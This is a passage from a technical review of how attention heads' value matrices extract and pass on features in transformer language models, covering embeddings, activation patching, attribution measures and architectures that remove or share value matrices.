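This is good evidence that a head can attach a property of one word to an unrelated word. The earlier head passes on at least the connection with Zambia. Showing that it extracts only this would also require showing that it discards the rest of "chikumbuso". The example also shows why the attended word can be a poor guide to what a later head takes. A value vector computed at "a" might also contain information about Zambia if the later head's W_V reads it, although the researchers traced only that information's effect on where the later head attends.

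### Do value vectors contain the meaning of a sentence?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested value vectors as a source of sentence embeddings in *LLM-based Embeddings*, published at the machine learning conference ICML. A sentence embedding is a single vector that represents a whole sentence, which lets a search engine, for example, compare sentences by meaning. Researchers usually make one from a model's hidden states (the residual stream at a given layer). Zhang and colleagues instead joined the value vectors of all heads in a layer, then averaged the result over every token and over several layers.

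They compared the results on 14 tasks, including search, clustering and judging how similar two sentences are. None of these methods required additional training or a special prompt:

| Embedding | Llama-2 7B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| hidden states, averaged over selected layers | 33.14 | 32.93 |
| weighted average of the last layer's hidden states | 40.46 | 28.03 |
| value vectors, averaged over selected layers | 52.25 | 51.59 |

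Qwen-3's heads share value matrices, so the pooled value vector has only 1,024 numbers, against 4,096 for a hidden state. The value matrices discard at least three quarters of the dimensions and still produce a better embedding.

But value vectors can't contain information that was missing from the hidden states they came from. In each layer, the average value vector is W_V applied to the average of the normalised hidden states:

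(1/n) Σ_j W_V x_j = W_V ((1/n) Σ_j x_j)

The improvement must therefore come either from changing how strongly different directions affect the comparison or from the normalisation before W_V. Pooling normalised hidden states without multiplying by W_V would help separate the two.

We also can't learn much about any particular head from this result, because the embedding for Llama-2 combines 32 heads in each of eight layers. One head might pass on the topic, another the grammatical number, and another nothing useful. We can't tell from a high score for the combination what each head passes on, or whether a given head copies words.

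Weighting the tokens equally also matters. When Zhang and colleagues used the last token's attention weights instead, the score for Llama-2 fell from 52.25 to 32.27. The heads collect these weighted sums at the last position, and without a special prompt the sums make a poor sentence embedding. When the prompt asked for the meaning of the sentence in one word, the score for these sums rose to 51.98. What the heads collect therefore depends strongly on what the model is about to write.

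The coordinates of value vectors are also arbitrary, so comparing the vectors directly makes the distances between sentences partly arbitrary. Multiplying by the output matrix removes this ambiguity. When the model was prompted to forecast the following text, the multiplication raised the score from 45.66 to 56.84 for Qwen-3, and from 54.69 to 54.98 for Llama-2. Part of the gain for Qwen-3 may have another cause, because the version without the output matrix also averaged the attention weights of different heads.

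### Making values readable from the start

The methods so far try to interpret ordinary values after training. *Legible-by-Construction*, a paper from July 2026, describes models whose values are easier to read by design. In the simplest version, each number in a value vector passes through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

v = σ(W_V x)

A value near 1 means a feature is present, and a value near 0 means it is absent. Training adds penalties that push the numbers towards 0 or away from intermediate values. The sigmoid also removes most of the freedom to change the basis, because rotating the numbers before or after it would generally change what the model computes. Each coordinate can therefore have its own meaning.

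A second version takes pairs of such numbers, a and b, and computes a × b for "both present" and a × (1 − b) for "a without b". A head can then detect something like "feminine and plural" in its values, which a linear value matrix can't do. But with either version, the attribution formula no longer divides the output exactly among the input features, because the values aren't linear in x.

The models have 125 million parameters and 12 layers. In the main designs, 44% to 62% of the value coordinates vary with the context and are clearly on or off for most tokens. The share rises to between 70% and 95% in the deeper layers. One coordinate responds to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", and another to "everyone", "users" and "politicians". Only about half of the coordinates that meet both conditions have a clear meaning.

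An earlier design constrained the output instead, forcing each head to write in terms of vocabulary tokens. The values collapsed to constants that did not depend on the text, because a constant was enough to make common words more likely. The later designs leave the output matrix unconstrained.

Using the simple sigmoid design in every head makes the values readable but worsens the model's predictions. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the ordinary model has a perplexity of 109.4 (lower is better) and an accuracy of 25.4%. With the sigmoid in every head, perplexity rises to between 146.2 and 209.6, depending on the penalties, and accuracy falls to between 21.4% and 23.1%. Using the sigmoid in only half the heads avoids most of this loss under some settings, with a perplexity of 110.0 in the best case. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences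 between the designs may be due to chance.

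## Checking by intervention that the extracted feature matters

Vocabulary tables, singular vectors and attribution scores describe what a head can write or how much a feature contributes to its output, but they don't show whether later layers use the feature. To test that, researchers keep the head's attention pattern fixed, change the value vector at one position, and measure how the model's answer changes. Sometimes they change only the value vector's component along one direction.

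With the pattern fixed, replacing v_j with v′_j changes the head's output at position i by exactly

A_ij W_O (v′_j − v_j)

Any change in the model's answer must start from this vector, which can be short even when A_ij is large.

### Large attention weights on small values

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each position adds instead of its attention weight:

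‖A_ij W_O (W_V x_j + b_V)‖

"Attention Is Not Only a Weight" applies the norm measure to BERT, an older Google model that reads text in both directions. BERT's heads attend heavily to a separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet earlier research had found that changing these attention weights hardly affects the model's predictions. The norm measure explains why, because the separator's transformed vector tends to be shorter when its attention weight is higher (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary tokens the correlation is only −0.06. This fits the idea that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect.

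Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words have shorter vectors. Counting the most common word as rank 1, the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mostly through the values. Informative words tend to be rare, so a similar effect may partly explain why Cho and colleagues found that heads in Llama 3.2-1B take more from them.

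Length alone doesn't show whether two contributions reinforce or cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore compare each contribution with the output o_i that it helps to form:

c_ij = A_ij × (‖W_OV x_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, W_OV x_j)

The contribution weights of one head add up to 1, and a position with a negative weight opposes the output. Suppose a head gives the first token an attention weight of 0.8 and a noun 0.2, and that along some direction it writes −0.5 for the first token and 5 for the noun. The contributions are −0.4 and 1, so the output is 0.6. Dividing each contribution by the output gives contribution weights of −0.67 and 1.67. The noun has the larger contribution weight, although the first token gets four times as much attention.

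The first token of a text often receives a lot of attention, regardless of which token it is. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well different factors predict the contribution weights in Llama-3.1-8B, here measured against the joint output of all heads in a layer. The table gives the share of variance that each factor explains.

| Factors multiplied together | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
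| attention weight alone | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| attention weight and direction | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| relative length and direction | 0.725 | 0.021 |

We can therefore infer very little from the attention weight about how much the first token contributes. We can infer more for later tokens, but still less than half.

These figures describe arithmetic inside a layer, so the researchers also set the values of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This damaged the predictions more when they scored tokens by contribution weight than when they scored them by attention or by vector length.

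They also found that a short value can matter. When they gradually shrank the first token's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions got steadily worse. This value points partly against those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, and the researchers think it cancels noise from many small attention weights. In the example above, the head's output would be zero at a weight of 0.91 on the first token, and at higher weights it would grow in the opposite direction. Some of the damage may come from changing 29 layers at once, which produces activations that did not occur in training.

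### Replacing only the value

A replacement value usually comes from a second run of the same model on a different input, a method called activation patching. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma et al., 2026) used it on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. Each image is a strip of panels with a shape and a letter in every panel. A typical question is which letter is inside the star, and the model answers after a colon.

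They inserted values from a source run, with a different image and question, into a target run. They designed the pairs so that the answer would reveal what the values carried:

- If they carried the source's answer, the model would give the source's letter.
- If they carried the requested shape, it would give the letter inside that shape in the target image.
- If they carried a location, it would give the letter that the target image has at that location.

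The researchers found 16 heads that bring information from the question to the colon. When they replaced only the values that these heads read, the model answered with the letter at the source's location in 87.5% of cases. Replacing the values at the shape word alone had this effect in 47.3% of cases, compared with 9.9% for the question mark that follows and at most 0.2% for any other single token. These heads attend to a word like "star" and take from it a location in the image that earlier heads stored at that word.

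Two further tests support this. In the first, the researchers altered what the earlier heads wrote at the shape word, but let the change affect an otherwise unaltered run only through the 16 heads' values. The answer changed as predicted in 89.0% of cases. In the second, they kept the alteration but restored the 16 heads' original values, and the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases.

In one patch, Gandikota and colleagues replaced the image values that the earlier heads read at the shape word, and the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases. They explain that these values carry only a panel's location, which is the same in both images. A value patch can only detect information that differs between the two inputs, so a null result doesn't show that the head takes no information from the token.

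*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses a value patch to distinguish copying a name from detecting that it has occurred before. The patch replaces only the value at the first mention of a repeated name. A head that copies names should then support the substituted name, while a head that only tracks repetition should behave as before. The heads that write most strongly towards the repeated name had the properties expected of name copiers.

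### What other interventions change

Many experiments change more than the value, which limits what they can show about W_V.

| Intervention | What changes | What an effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| replace one value | the value at one position | the head passes on something that differs there |
| replace a head's whole result | values and attention weights | the head matters, through where it looks or what it takes |
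| block attention to a position | that value drops out and the other weights grow | the model needs something from that position |
| replace the attention pattern | only the weights | it matters where the head looks |

Blocking a position raises the other attention weights, because the weights must still sum to one. If a head gives three positions weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first raises the others to 0.75 and 0.25. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) avoids this by setting the position's value vector to zero and leaving the weights unchanged. Removing the word from the input would be a worse test, because it would change the queries and keys too. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) inserts or freezes attention patterns instead of patching values, and finds that a substantial part of the effect it studies depends on where a few heads attend.

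Grouped-query attention complicates value patches, because changing one value affects every head in the group. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) therefore replaces each head's result just before the output matrix. This lets each head be patched separately, but the replacement also depends on the source run's attention weights. The paper compares each patch with two controls. One takes the replacement from a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens, so any effect that remains can't depend on the particular tokens. The other patches the same number of unrelated heads.

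### How an intervention can mislead

Setting a value to zero doesn't necessarily remove its information. In the queens and kings example, the head that reads plural has a value of 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones. Zeroing the value at "queens" therefore gives later layers the value for a singular noun, while zeroing it at "king" changes nothing, even if the model relies on this head to recognise singular nouns.

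Replacing the value with an average avoids this problem, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that it removes only information that varies across the reference texts. If every reference text has a plural noun, the average is 1, and the replacement leaves "queens" unchanged. If half of them do, the average is 0.5, which no real noun produces. One can instead insert values from other texts one at a time and average the effects, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains is not the same as inserting the average value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that patching between two real prompts tends to keep the model closer to its normal activations than ablation does.

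Backup heads can hide the effect of removing a head. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the simplest case, in which two heads do the same job, so removing either does little damage but removing both does a lot. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives a model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measures how much better the model predicts the tokens the second time. The five heads already known as induction heads account for only 60.8% of this gain. Other heads provide redundant support, though each seems almost useless on its own.

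Patching a single direction can also create an effect that the head doesn't normally have. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a demonstration of this by Makelov and colleagues, in which the patch activates a dormant pathway. Suppose the source value is 2 higher than the target value along a direction a, which later layers ignore, and equal to it along a perpendicular direction b, which later layers use. Patching the direction halfway between a and b adds 1 along each. The change along b alters the answer, although b carries no information about the text.

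Replacing the whole value would add 2 along a and leave the answer unchanged, so comparing the two patches reveals the problem. The verb agreement head in Pythia-1B passes a similar check, since averaging out only the best direction had nearly the same effect as averaging out the head's whole output. Choosing the direction after multiplying by W_O is also safer, because angles between value vectors depend on the head's arbitrary basis.

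### Taking a fact from a subject

Geva and colleagues wanted to know how "Apple" reaches the last position of a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 xl and GPT-J, and kept only prompts that the model completes correctly.

The first experiment blocked attention from the last position to the subject in several neighbouring layers at once. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, most strongly in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is owned by") therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

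By then, early feed-forward networks have added much of the information about related words to the representation of the subject's last token. In GPT-2 xl, removing their output at this token, ten layers at a time, reduced the share of related words among the representation's 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens by about 88%. Removing attention outputs in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

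The attention layers then select one attribute. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer had an average rank of 999.5 in the subject's own representation at that point, so attention doesn't just pass on the most prominent word. That rank is still in roughly the top 2% of a 50,000-token vocabulary, though, and the unembedding matrix may understate how clearly a middle layer represents the answer.

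How much of this selection happens in W_OV is less certain. For 30.2% of the successful cases in GPT-2 xl and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose vocabulary table links one of the subject's tokens to the answer. These tables start from plain embeddings, so in those cases the head's weights contain some of the association. In another test, Geva and colleagues fed the subject's early representations to later attention layers, and successful extraction fell by up to 50%. The earlier processing therefore matters, but the substitution changes the keys as well as the values. Keeping the attention weights fixed would show how much of the loss comes from the values.

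W_OV also can't let a single head choose an attribute to fit the question, because the value at "Beats Music" is the same whichever later position attends to it. The choice has to come from where heads attend and how their outputs add up. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes some heads that attend to the subject and extract a particular kind of attribute, even when the prompt is about a different one. Other heads attend to the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a whole set of countries. Both kinds can support the right answer. For the subject heads, the paper forces all attention onto the subject's last token and reads off the output, which isolates W_OV better than blocking attention does.

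The relative importance of attention and feed-forward layers may also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models. Early feed-forward layers mattered most in the GPT models and most Llama models, but early attention layers mattered more in models based on Qwen.

Their tests don't fully agree, however. They added noise to the subject and measured how much restoring individual components helped the model recover the answer. Early attention seemed important in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, but cutting out the attention layers with the most concentrated effect reduced the recovery by only 8%, while cutting out feed-forward layers reduced it by 84%. When they removed five attention layers at a time, the subject's representation lost many related words. Choe and colleagues trust this last test more because information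 can bypass a single layer. But removing five layers also disturbs the model more, so the conclusion about Qwen is tentative.

The factual recall experiments support the view that attention heads extract information, but mostly information that earlier layers had already added. They give weaker evidence about W_V itself, since most of them change more than the values.

### Copying the word or copying its meaning

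The concept heads and token heads in Llama-2-7B provide a clearer separation. Feucht and colleagues identified concept heads by their effect on the second token of a repeated word and token heads by their effect on the next token in a random series.

A head might raise later tokens only because it copies several tokens at once. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with random tokens in place of real words. Even the largest effects were at least three times smaller, so the concept heads seem to depend on meaningful units. The scores for the two kinds of copying were also uncorrelated across heads.

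Without its token heads, a model paraphrases both sentences and code. In one example, Llama-3-8B had to repeat a Python loop but wrote an equivalent, more compact list comprehension. The remaining concept heads preserved the meaning but not the exact wording. The separation between token and concept heads is weaker for single-token words, probably because token heads can then help with meaning too.

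Translation experiments give the best evidence that concept heads carry meaning independently of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a prompt that translates a word from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese, such as the Chinese word for "child" when the Spanish word meant "child". Inserting the outputs of a different set of heads, which carry information about the task, changed the output language but not the meaning.

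These patches replace whole head outputs, so they don't isolate the values. The later work on word analogies is more direct because it uses only the heads' W_OV matrices. The sum of these matrices for 80 concept heads has full rank, so it doesn't discard any direction. But Feucht and colleagues found that keeping only its 256 strongest singular directions, out of 4,096, didn't make the analogies less accurate, so the relevant information fits in a much smaller space. The same was true for the token heads and spelling. Plural nouns worked with either set of heads, perhaps because a plural is both a change of meaning and an added "s".

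Researchers have since used the same approach on images. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) combines the weights of heads that read text in pictures. The resulting matrix also describes parts of an image that contain no text, such as feathers on a bird's wing. In four models, the space that this matrix reads from affects how the model describes images. In a language task, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) found that removing concept-copying heads made models much worse at choosing a person's pronoun.

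The concept heads mostly copy meaning that earlier layers have already assembled. The heads' value-output matrices still extract to some extent, because they pass on the meaning more strongly than the spelling when a vector contains both. This is feature copying in which the feature is a whole word's meaning rather than a single property.

### Heads that seem to favour facts

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* shows why a better answer after an intervention is limited evidence of what a head does. As the copying tests showed, strengthening two heads in GPT-2 small produced many more true answers when the prompt contained a false statement, but also made the model less likely to repeat a true one.

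Campregher and colleagues did almost the opposite of a value patch. They multiplied the attention weight on the stated answer and left its value unchanged, which makes the head's contribution from that position longer without changing its direction. If that contribution lowers "Indonesian", multiplying the attention weight by ten makes it lower "Indonesian" ten times as much.

The value at "Indonesian" could also contain something about English, because the earlier words mention Australia. But heads that mainly retrieved the true answer wouldn't suppress that answer when the prompt states it.

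Controls show that the effect is specific to these heads. Multiplying the attention of random heads in the same layers by up to ten mostly left the false answer in place. The size of the effect depends on the prompt's wording. When a separate sentence introduced the subject before the false statement but not before the question, GPT-2 gave 2,186 true answers in 10,000 prompts without intervention. Multiplying the attention by five raised this to 7,651. With the original wording, where the false statement and the question had the same form, the count rose from 412 to 5,032. The researchers suggest that a repeated sentence pattern makes the model more likely to copy.

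Very large changes break the model. With the original wording and a factor of 100, GPT-2 gave only 70 true answers. After such a change, the attention weights no longer sum to one, so the head writes a far longer vector than it normally would.

Pythia-6.9B seems to recall more facts of its own. When the true answer didn't appear in the subject's name, strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. Suppressing the false copy can also explain the increase, because other parts of the model are then more likely to supply the fact.

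These experiments therefore do not support the idea that the strengthened heads extract facts or copy a fact's meaning. The heads do take information from the attended position to determine which token to suppress, but the true answer mostly comes from elsewhere.

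## Training models with the value matrix removed or shared

Intervening on a trained model can show that it relies on what a head takes from a position, but not whether it needed a learned value matrix. To test this, researchers train models from scratch with the value matrix fixed, tied to another matrix or shared between heads. If each head has to learn its own way of extracting features, these models should predict text worse. Most do, but often only slightly, and the result depends on what else the design changes.

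### What an identity matrix does to a head

The value matrices of the twelve heads in one layer of GPT-2 small can be stacked into a single 768 × 768 matrix. Removing W_V means fixing this stacked matrix to the identity, and removing W_O means doing the same with the layer's joint output matrix. With both removed, head 1 takes coordinates 1 to 64 of the residual stream and writes its result back to them, head 2 does the same with coordinates 65 to 128, and so on.

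In such a model, the W_OV of each head is a diagonal matrix with 64 ones and 704 zeros, so each head still discards 704 dimensions, as an ordinary head does. But training can't change which dimensions the head reads, and the head can't read one feature and write another.

Other layers can compensate by changing what is in the slice. In the example with the queens and kings, suppose a head's slice contains only the "plural verb due" coordinate. At "queens", (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), that coordinate is 0, so the head passes on nothing. If an earlier feed-forward network writes a 1 to "plural verb due" at every plural noun, "queens" becomes (1, 0, 1, 1, 1). With a weight of 0.7 on "queens", the head now writes 0.7 to that coordinate at "king", as the head with a learned W_V did. The feed-forward network does the extraction before the head reads the position.

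Fixed slices also restrict how heads work together. Because their slices don't overlap, head 2 in a later layer can't read anything that head 1 wrote unless a feed-forward network in between moves the information into head 2's slice.

### Models without learned value and output matrices

He and Hofmann (2023), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, trained models of this kind on about 700 million tokens of Python code. The models had 18 blocks (each an attention layer and a feed-forward network), a width of 768 and 12 heads. They also removed the skip connection around attention, which adds the heads' output to the existing residual stream. Without this connection, the attention layer's output replaces the stream.

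Simply deleting this connection makes training fail or slow down, because repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions more and more alike. He and Hofmann therefore used a modified form of attention. If x_j^h is the slice of head h at position j, the new slice at position i is

α_h x_i^h + β_h Σ_j A_ij x_j^h − γ_h Σ_j C_ij x_j^h

where C gives equal weight to every visible position, and α_h, β_h and γ_h are learned numbers that start at 1. At the start of training the attention pattern A equals C, so the last two terms cancel and each position keeps its own content. Later, the head can add what it attends to and subtract the average.

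After the same number of training steps, the model with identity matrices had essentially the same loss as a standard transformer, with 146 million parameters instead of 167 million. The researchers also trained a version in which the matrices started at the identity but could move away from it:

W_V = α_V I + β_V ΔW_V

Here ΔW_V is a learned matrix, and the output matrix had the same form. In almost all layers, the ratio β_V/α_V shrank towards zero during training, so the matrices returned to the identity. The final loss was 1.194, compared with 1.178 with fixed matrices. The trainable version can represent everything the fixed one can (by setting ΔW_V to zero), so its higher loss must come from the training process.

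The value matrix of the first layer was an exception because it stayed away from the identity. Keeping it gave a very small improvement, so He and Hofmann left it in their final design. They point out that it acts directly on the token embeddings. At that point, no feed-forward network has yet arranged useful content in the slices.

When He and Hofmann restored the skip connection around attention, the result reversed. Identity matrices did slightly worse than learned ones, and when the matrices were free to change, many more of them moved away from the identity. He and Hofmann have no satisfying explanation, but they suspect that the skip connection and the attention output interfere with each other when both carry the same coordinates. GPT-2 has this skip connection, so the comparison in which learned matrices helped is more relevant to models like it.

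The simplified design also worked on other tasks. A 16-layer BERT-style model scored 78.4 on a set of language understanding tests, against 78.9 for the standard design, a difference within the variation between runs. On books, a 12-layer version reached a perplexity of 22.37, against 22.39 for a model that kept its value and output matrices and computed attention and the feed-forward network in parallel. The simplified version had 15% fewer parameters than that model. All these models had between 100 and 300 million parameters.

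### Identity-like structure in ordinary models

He and Hofmann cite Trockman and Kolter's *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023) as evidence that trained transformers tend towards the identity anyway. However, that paper's main finding is that in image models trained on ImageNet, the product of a layer's joint output and value matrices tends to have a clearly negative diagonal, so it resembles minus the identity. In GPT-2 the diagonal is often positive, but the pattern is less clear.

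The sign matters in training. Trockman and Kolter trained a small image model with 12 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and varied only the starting weights:

| Starting weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| standard | 86.74% |
| special query and key weights only | 89.17% |
| the same, with value-output product near plus the identity | 89.65% |
| the same, with value-output product near minus the identity | 91.38% |

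They suggest that a negative diagonal helps the model detect edges by letting it subtract neighbouring patches from one another. For language models, they saw no benefit from imitating GPT-2's positive diagonal.

A strong diagonal is also compatible with feature extraction. The product of the joint matrices is the sum of the W_OV matrices of all heads in the layer, so it can't show what any one head does. A head that reads "plural" and writes "plural verb due" adds nothing to the diagonal. Even the starting weights in the experiment combined the identity with a random matrix of about equal strength.

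### Using the keys as values

Instead of fixing W_V, one can set it equal to W_K, so that the same vector determines both whether a head attends to a position and what it takes from there. Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, trained language models with 300 million and 1.2 billion parameters in this way, on about 10 billion tokens each. They also tested designs in which heads share matrices. Lower numbers are better:

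| Design | Loss, 300M | Perplexity, 300M | Perplexity, 1.2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate queries, keys and values | 1.63 | 5.11 | 5.004 |
| values equal to keys | 1.66 | 5.27 | 5.128 |
| keys and values shared within groups of four heads | 1.64 | 5.15 | 5.030 |
| one key and one value matrix for all heads | 1.65 | 5.19 | 5.057 |
| groups of four, values equal to keys | 1.67 | 5.32 | 5.158 |
| one matrix for all keys and values | 1.68 | 5.36 | 5.212 |

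Setting values equal to keys raised perplexity by 3.1% in the smaller model and 2.5% in the larger one. Part of the increase may come from having fewer parameters (285 million instead of 306 million in the smaller model), since the experiments didn't include a standard model of the reduced size. Using one matrix for queries, keys and values raised perplexity much more, to 6.41.

On five multiple-choice tests, the larger model's average accuracy fell from 36.4% to 36.0%. But both versions scored close to chance on several of these tests, including about 50% on one with two options, so the small difference is weak evidence of how useful the models are.

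A head with equal keys and values can still extract features, because the shared matrix is learned and each head keeps its own W_O. But the same 64 numbers must hold both the head's matching information and its content. The head can use some of them for each purpose, since the query can be zero along directions that hold content and W_O can ignore directions used only for matching. The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends by rhyme and copies a line break could work like this, with a few numbers for the rhyme and a few for the line break.

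Kayyam and colleagues offer two explanations for the small loss. The value matrix may matter less than people assume, or the key matrix may have enough capacity to serve as both. To support the second explanation, they report that the key and value matrices of standard models have a cosine similarity of 0.73. This figure is hard to interpret if it compares the matrices entry by entry, because a change of basis inside the head would change the similarity but not what the model computes.

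Tied values have worked less well in other experiments. In *Grouped Value Attention* (2026), the loss of a model with equal keys and values stayed higher than that of ordinary grouped-query attention, so the final design computes keys from values with a learned linear map. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) ties the two only partly, with the value using the whole shared vector and the key reusing half of it. Applying rotary position encoding to the shared half made the model worse, even when the researchers reversed the rotation before using that half as part of the value.

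### Fixed transforms in place of W_V

Meco, Hamdan and Cetin (2026), in *Learned Queries and Keys Are All You Need*, replaced the value with the key or with a fixed transform of it. They used a four-block image model with about half a million parameters and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Value | Accuracy, with standard deviation |
|---|---|
| learned separately | 76.04% ± 0.53 |
| the key itself | 76.16% ± 0.04 |
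| discrete cosine transform of the key | 76.14% ± 0.81 |
| Walsh–Hadamard transform of the key | 76.83% ± 0.76 |
| shearlet filter of the key | 77.32% ± 0.35 |

The cosine and Walsh–Hadamard transforms multiply each head's key by a fixed invertible matrix T. The output matrix comes next, so the head computes

W_O (T W_K x) = (W_O T) W_K x

Since W_O is learned, it can absorb T, so these two designs can compute the same functions as the design that uses the key itself. Any difference in accuracy therefore comes from training or chance.

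The shearlet filter is different because it combines information from neighbouring image patches before the head reads them. Each head also learns how to mix 31 such filters. The shearlet model's higher accuracy may come from this extra processing, which the standard model lacks, so it isn't good evidence that a learned value matrix is unnecessary.

In another design, Meco and colleagues built values from the signs and sizes of the queries and keys, and also replaced the softmax. Accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on Tiny ImageNet, in one run each. Because they changed both parts at once, the drop can't be attributed to the values alone. None of these experiments used text.

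### Routing through value space

Gao and Xu (2026), in *Keyless Attention*, remove the key matrix and keep W_V. A head compares its query directly with the value vectors, after an additional learned matrix W_R has adapted the query:

score_ij = (W_R W_Q x_i) · (W_V x_j) / √d_head

They trained five models from scratch on about 30 million tokens of Wikipedia text, going through the text several times. The table gives the lowest validation loss of each:

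| Architecture | Parameters | Standard | Keyless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 280M | 3.518 | 3.522 |
| GPT-2, 36 layers | 557M | 3.512 | 3.504 |
| Pythia | 410M | 3.713 | 3.669 |
| Qwen2 | 1.5B | 3.538 | 3.520 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 3.681 | 3.653 |

The keyless models did as well or better, but 30 million tokens is very little text for models of this size, and all of them eventually overfitted. Gao and Xu also trained standard and keyless versions of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 architecture on a single pass through about a billion tokens. The standard version did better, with a perplexity of 24.83 against 25.80 for the keyless one. The keyless models' advantage on the small dataset may therefore come from reduced overfitting.

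The design is closely related to setting values equal to keys. After training, W_R and W_Q can merge into a single query matrix, leaving one matrix for queries and one for both keys and values. In GPT-2, a model with equal keys and values could learn that merged matrix directly. But in the 12-layer model, equal keys and values gave a worse loss than standard attention, while the version with W_R matched it. As with the identity matrices, the loss depends on how the model trains as well as on what it can represent.

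These results are about keyless models, which have no W_K, so the value matrix must also preserve the information that determines where the head attends. Gao and Xu prove that a keyless head can reproduce a standard head's scores if W_V reads all the directions that W_K uses for those scores. This condition is not guaranteed to hold with several heads.

### One value matrix for several heads

Grouped-query attention tests a different part of the claim, because the value matrix is still learned but several heads share it. According to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026), Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads per layer but 8 key-value heads. In the extreme case, multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one key matrix and one value matrix.

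In the 300-million-parameter model of Kayyam and colleagues, each head has 64 dimensions and the residual stream has 1,024. With multi-query attention, all 16 heads in a layer read the same 64 dimensions, so attention in that layer can't pass on anything from the other 960. Perplexity rises only from 5.11 to 5.19, which includes the effect of sharing the keys. When heads share keys and values in groups of four, it rises to 5.15.

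So heads in one layer don't need to read different directions for the model to predict text well, as long as they can attend to different positions and write different outputs. The model's 20 layers don't share value matrices, so together they could in principle still read all 1,024 directions.

DeepSeek-V3 uses a less strict form of sharing, called latent attention. It compresses each token's vector into 512 numbers that all heads in the layer share, plus 64 that encode the token's position. Each head then computes its own keys and values from the shared 512, so heads can still extract different features.

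### Where the extraction goes

A change of basis shows how a model can do without W_V and still extract the same features. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, prove that any one of the query, key and value matrices can become the identity if other weights absorb the change. For the value matrix, let W be the stacked 768 × 768 matrix of a layer, and suppose it is invertible. Replace the residual stream x by

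x′ = W x

The slice of x′ that belongs to head h is now W_V^h x, the value vector that the head previously computed. The value matrix can therefore be the identity. The query and key matrices must be multiplied by W^-1 to undo the change of basis, and earlier layers must write their outputs in the new basis. The head takes the same information as before, but reads it directly from its slice.

Value matrices in ordinary models may therefore extract features even if a model trained without W_V reaches a low loss. Pythia 12B could no longer name capitals after Elhelo and Geva removed 75 of its heads, though a differently designed model might have learned to do so without them. A trained GPT-2 also can't be expected to work if W_V is replaced with the identity, because its earlier layers never learned to arrange the slices for this purpose.

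Two things limit the change of basis in a real transformer. Normalisation generally doesn't commute with it, and each layer would need a different W, but skip connections keep the residual stream in a single basis between layers. Karbevski and Mijoski prove that, without normalisation, the method works for one layer of a model with all its skip connections. They also prove that it works for every layer if the only skip connections are those around attention, or if all layers share the same weights. He and Hofmann's main design meets neither condition and also fixes the output matrices, so the proof doesn't explain their result.

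Karbevski and Mijoski tested the idea only on the query matrix and left the same experiment with W_V for future work. They trained 12-layer models with W_Q fixed to the identity, which reduced the parameter count from 124 million to 117 million. After they adjusted the learning rate and the scale of the attention scores, these models reached the same loss as the standard model, 2.944. Standard models cut to a similar size in other ways reached 2.955 and 2.956.

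## Training deep layers on values that ignore context

The models with a fixed, tied or shared value matrix still computed their values from the residual stream, which in deep layers contains much more than the token itself. Other experiments compute some or all of the values from the original token instead, so that a head takes the same thing from "king" in every text.

In the example with the queens and kings, if an earlier head has stored "plural verb due" at "king", a later head can read this from the stream but not from the embedding of "king". But if an earlier head has mixed the two nouns together, the stream at "king" wrongly contains some plural, and no W_V can distinguish this from plural that came from the word itself. A head that reads plural from the embedding gets the correct value, 0.

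With either input, the head's output depends on the context, because the queries and keys still come from the stream and determine where the head attends.

### Mixing in the first layer's values

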